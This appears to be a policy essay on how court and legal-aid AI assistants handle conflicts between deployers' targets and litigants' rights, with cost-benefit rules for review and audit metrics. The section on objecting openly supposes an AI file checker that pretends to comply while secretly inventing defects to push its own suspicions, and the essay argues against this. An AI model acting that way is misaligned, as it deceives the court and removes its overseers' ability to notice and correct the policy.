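If the court wanted the case closed, an obedient assistant might tell a jailed defendant that he could be home tonight if he pleaded guilty. That answer is true, but it is misleading if it leaves out the conviction. A loyal adviser would ask about the evidence and his circumstances, then make a recommendation. An assistant that served the court's legal purpose would explain that a guilty plea gives up his right to a trial and that a conviction could harm him after his release. It would add that his lawyer can ask the judge to release him while the case continues. Under the developers'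 rules, the assistant would also explain these things and help him get urgent legal help.

On every view except perhaps simple obedience, the defendant should speak to his lawyer before five. The court's assistant should send the lawyer a message that includes the deadline, and explain the consequences of a plea to the defendant in general terms. It should not estimate his chances, since it has probably not seen the evidence and it works for the court that would sentence him. A public defender's assistant could give an estimate, because it works for his side and his lawyer could check it.

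The assistant should also warn him at the start not to describe what happened. The Colorado Judicial Branch considers it unsettled whether the law protects conversations with an AI system from disclosure, as it does conversations with a lawyer. If he types that he was in the shop but took nothing, the prosecutor may be able to use his admission that he was there.

One of CEPEJ's safeguards could backfire in this case. It calls for AI systems that "promote alternatives to imprisonment" in decisions about liberty. This may be good advice for sentencing, but a plea to time served is also an alternative to more time in jail, so a tool designed to promote alternatives could push an innocent man to plead guilty.

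### A legal-aid office has to turn people away

A tenant applies to a legal-aid office that can accept only 375 of its 1,000 applicants. She has ten days to respond to an eviction suit, and her case would take 25 hours. The office has told its intake tool to prefer cases that take less than ten hours.

The case for obeying the deployer is stronger here than in a court, because a legal-aid office can usually choose its clients. The tool cannot be fully loyal to every applicant when the office must refuse 625 of them. The legal purpose of courts gives little guidance on how a charity should spend its time, although it supports telling applicants the truth. The developers' rules fit this case best. Under them, the tool should apply the office's priorities without leaving the tenant worse off for having asked for help.

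All four views allow the refusal, and none gives a good reason to delay it. If the tool keeps her waiting for nine days, she will have one day left to respond. It should tell her immediately that the office probably cannot take her case, remind her of the deadline and suggest somewhere else to go. It should also explain that the reason is a lack of room, since she might give up a good defence if she thought the office had found her case weak. Urgent refusals should also go to a staff member who can make exceptions.

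She may well ask a chatbot next. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) surveyed 3,287 people in the UK. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with an AI chatbot. Many of the disputes concerned matters that legal aid mostly doesn't cover. An office that checked a few public tools could refer her to a reliable one.

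### What a deployer may tell its assistant

A deployer may limit how much help its assistant gives, but it should not use the assistant to leave people knowing less about their rights than if they had never consulted it, or to hide a legal defect from the person who makes the decision.

| Tool | Instruction it should follow | Instruction it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Court chatbot | Discuss only housing cases, in under 150 words | Hide the right to a hearing from people who ask about settling |
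| File checker | Check the oldest requests first | Mark unchecked requirements as satisfied |
| Drafting tool | Use the judge's preferred format | Leave out claims that would need a hearing |
| Jail assistant | Give no opinion on whether to accept a plea | Describe going home without mentioning the conviction |
| Legal-aid intake tool | Give priority to families with children | Tell people they have no case when the office has no room |

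Limits on length and scope can do harm if the assistant applies them badly. If a tenant has three days to respond to a lawsuit, an answer limited to 150 words should include that deadline. A chatbot that cannot discuss debt should say so when somebody asks about it, not only in a notice at the start.

The order in which staff review requests can also become a problem. Suppose a file checker flags 100 requests a week and always lists the quickest first, but staff can review only 80. The 20 that take longest are left over each week, so after ten weeks 200 are waiting, and staff may never reach them. A court may choose the order, but it should also set a maximum wait.

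### Why the assistant should object openly

If an instruction goes beyond these limits, the assistant can say so, decline that part of the work or refer the matter to a person. It should not pretend to comply while working against the court. For instance, a file checker built on a model that distrusted debt buyers should not invent defects to make attorneys read the files more closely.

This might save a few debtors from wrongful judgments, but the model could easily be wrong about which ones. In the Los Angeles trial, students using the assistant were right only 57% of the time when they rejected a request over the last payment date or the time limit. A tool that secretly acted on suspicions like these would delay many sound claims, and the court could not correct a policy it did not know about. An attorney who discovered the invented defects might also start to ignore real ones.

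The court needs to make somebody responsible for handling the assistant's objections. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) ask judicial staff to report suspected harm and stop using a tool that may violate human rights. The judicial organisation should then suspend the tool while it investigates. The Colorado Judicial Branch suggests naming a lawyer with the authority to halt content or features that fail its standards. A court could give this role to a judge who is not responsible for meeting its case targets. The file checker should not contact the debtor itself, because a court's tool would then be helping one side without the judge's knowledge.

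### Whether this usurps the court's authority

A file checker that reports a missing record leaves the decision to the judge, even if it can refuse the court's instructions. Under CEPEJ's guidelines, AI output never binds judges, and they don't have to justify departing from it. A court administrator would have a serious objection that the court was no longer in charge if the software could block a judgment.

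Courts also expect their human staff to refuse some instructions. If an administrator told a clerk to certify an incomplete file as complete, the clerk should refuse, and few people would say the clerk had usurped the judge's authority.

The objection is stronger when the law is unsettled, as with the stricter reading of the hearsay rules that some Los Angeles judges are considering. Until they adopt it, the file checker should apply the court's current reading and, at most, note that the file might fail the stricter one. A tool that stopped work over every doubtful signature would also have too much control over the court. The checker should therefore refuse rarely, and only on the basis of a rule that staff can look up.

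### When to send a case for full review

Staff do not have time to review every file thoroughly, so the court needs a way to choose. One rule is to send a case for full review when:

p × H × d > C

Here p is the chance of a serious error, H is the harm it would cause, d is the chance that a review would catch it, and C is the cost of the review.

For debt cases in Los Angeles, suppose p is 4%, the share of audited judgments that the court should have refused. Let H be $3,000, d be one half and C be $15, which pays for nine minutes of an attorney's time at $100 an hour. The expected benefit is then 0.04 × $3,000 × 0.5 = $60, four times the cost. On these assumptions, the court should fully review every request.

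The assumptions are rough, but the conclusion doesn't require them to be exact. If the true error rate were 2%, the benefit would still be $30. The one-half figure is the share of ownership defects that students caught, and they caught a larger share of serious defects overall. Mistakes of around $3,000 also happen. In September 2025, the Santa Barbara Superior Court corrected a default judgment that had left out $2,650 of the defendant's payments. The harm may be smaller if the person owed the money and the creditor had only mislaid a document. It may be larger if the creditor uses the judgment to take wages, seize money from a bank account or put a claim on the person's home, as the Debt Collection Lab describes.

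Reviewers also make mistakes that harm creditors. Students using the assistant rejected about 9% of requests that had no defect serious enough for refusal. If each such mistake cost the creditor $100, the average cost of a review would rise by about $9, to $24. The benefit would still be more than twice that.

The rule becomes more selective once a file checker has sorted the requests. With the other figures unchanged, a review is worth its $15 cost if the chance of error is above 1%. Suppose the checker flags 18% of requests, and 20% of those contain a serious error, compared with 0.5% of the rest. A review is then worth $300 for a flagged request and $7.50 for an unflagged one. Out of 30,000 requests, the court would review the 5,400 flagged ones for $81,000 and prevent about 540 wrongful judgments. Reviewing the other 24,600 would cost $369,000 and prevent only about 60 more.

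### What the calculation leaves out

Those 60 people would lose their cases because the tool had rated their files as safe. The tool is also likely to give low estimates for the kinds of error it cannot detect. The court should therefore review some unflagged files at random. Reviewing one in 50 would cover 492 files and cost $7,380. Finding a single mistake this way could be worth far more than $3,000 if hundreds of other files contained it, as happened with the train companies' prosecutions in England.

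Like the *Mathews* balancing test, the calculation gives little protection to people with small debts, however poor they are. For a $500 debt, the expected benefit of a full review is only $10, so the court would skip it. Stanford Law School's *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts* says these cases are usually between an institution with a lawyer and an individual without one. If debt buyers learned that the court never fully reviewed small claims, they might take less care over them, and the error rate would rise. A court could avoid both problems by using the same figure for harm whatever the size of the debt.

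No dollar figure for a month in jail is likely to be convincing. Even if the court agreed on a figure, the rule might let the court leave a prisoner's petition unread because few petitions succeed. CEPEJ instead calls for comprehensive human review of every AI-assisted decision that might take away someone's liberty. CEPEJ's rule is better for the petition and the plea, although the calculation could still help a judge decide which petitions to read first.

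A court also cannot use the calculation to excuse itself from a legal requirement. If a statute bars the court from entering judgment without certain records, staff have to check for them even when the debt is small.

### What to measure besides closures

American courts often use CourTools, a set of ten performance measures from the National Center for State Courts. They include the clearance rate, the age of pending cases, the cost per case and employee satisfaction. None directly measures whether the court's decisions were correct. The measure closest to the litigant's point of view is a survey on access and fairness. *High Performance Court Framework And CourTools* (Klaversma, 2016) describes it as a way to ask all court users about their experience in the courthouse, so it misses debtors who never went there.

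A court that uses AI should therefore also audit a random sample of closed files for errors. If the true error rate is 4%, a sample of 300 should contain about 12 errors, though the count could easily range from 5 to 19 by chance. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a very bad tool, but not to detect a modest improvement. To show reliably that a new tool had cut the error rate from 4% to 2%, the court would need about 1,100 files from before the change and 1,100 from after.

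The court should also track reversals, although they cover only appealed cases. Judgments that are later set aside, or cancelled, can reveal mistakes involving people who never appeared, but they may come very late. Orrick's *California appellate court reverses lower court ruling on 2006 debt* (2025) describes a man who says he never lived at the address where the lawsuit was delivered in 2006. In September 2025, an appeals court revived his attempt to cancel the default judgment. A court should count set-asides by the year of the original judgment, and should not assume that a low figure for recent years means few mistakes. It also should not make a low figure a target, because judges could meet it by refusing to cancel bad judgments.

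The court could check whether a chatbot helps litigants by asking them afterwards when their response is due and what will happen if they do nothing. Suppose 90 out of 100 users say that the chatbot was helpful, but only 60 know their deadline. The second figure, which a satisfaction survey would not measure, is more worrying for the court. Lange argues that a developer that relies on satisfaction scores may fail in its duty of care, because they are an imperfect guide to users' interests. The Colorado Judicial Branch also suggests keeping a register of errors, comparing results between groups such as English and Spanish speakers, and linking use of a tool to case outcomes.

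Few courts seem to collect this information. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) lists 176 digital tools for justice systems, mostly in Europe, but says that countries do not yet systematically collect data on AI's effects. It found no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. The Los Angeles trial did find that reviews were more accurate, but not in live cases.

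### How published guidance handles these conflicts

UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the National Center for State Courts all say in their published guidance that people should make judicial decisions. The guidance is less clear about what a tool should do when the court's targets conflict with a litigant's rights.

Under UNESCO's draft guidelines, courts should evaluate how a tool affects people, publish regular reports on its impact and performance, and let people challenge decisions made with its help. But when staff use a tool that their organisation has not vetted, they should protect both "the organization's objectives" and the human rights of the people affected, and the draft doesn't say which comes first. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* reports that the final guidelines are meant to make courts more efficient without undermining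 fairness or fundamental rights, which suggests that rights should limit how far courts pursue speed. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI tools in Argentina have raised case processing by nearly 300%, but that figure doesn't measure whether the decisions were sound.

CEPEJ is firmer. It says that AI should not weaken procedural safeguards, and that courts should be able to return to their old systems if AI does not objectively improve their services. To judge improvement, it suggests user surveys, comparisons with earlier performance, the time that cases take, and feedback from judges, staff, lawyers and citizens, but it does not explicitly include an audit of whether decisions were correct.

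CEPEJ also recommends trying out AI on payment orders, small claims and similar matters in which all the evidence is in documents. These are sensible places to start because the work is fairly standard. But defendants may not respond, so a court that followed this advice would especially need to audit for errors.

*Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025), published by the AI Policy Consortium of the Thomson Reuters Institute and the US National Center for State Courts, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It rates drafting an opinion as moderate risk and any use that may affect a person's rights as high risk. Since most judicial opinions affect somebody's rights, a court could reasonably put its drafting tool at either level. The guide also lists questions to ask before adopting a tool, including "who will be harmed and at what potential cost?"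 That question is more useful than the risk levels because the answer depends on the case as well as the task.

Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026) describes a team that tried to sort litigants' uses of AI into traffic-light colours but found it very difficult, because the same use could be low-risk or high-risk depending on the context. Courts face the same difficulty with their own tools. A summary that leaves out one sentence may do no harm in a dispute over a parking space, but it could keep the prisoner in the earlier example from getting a hearing.
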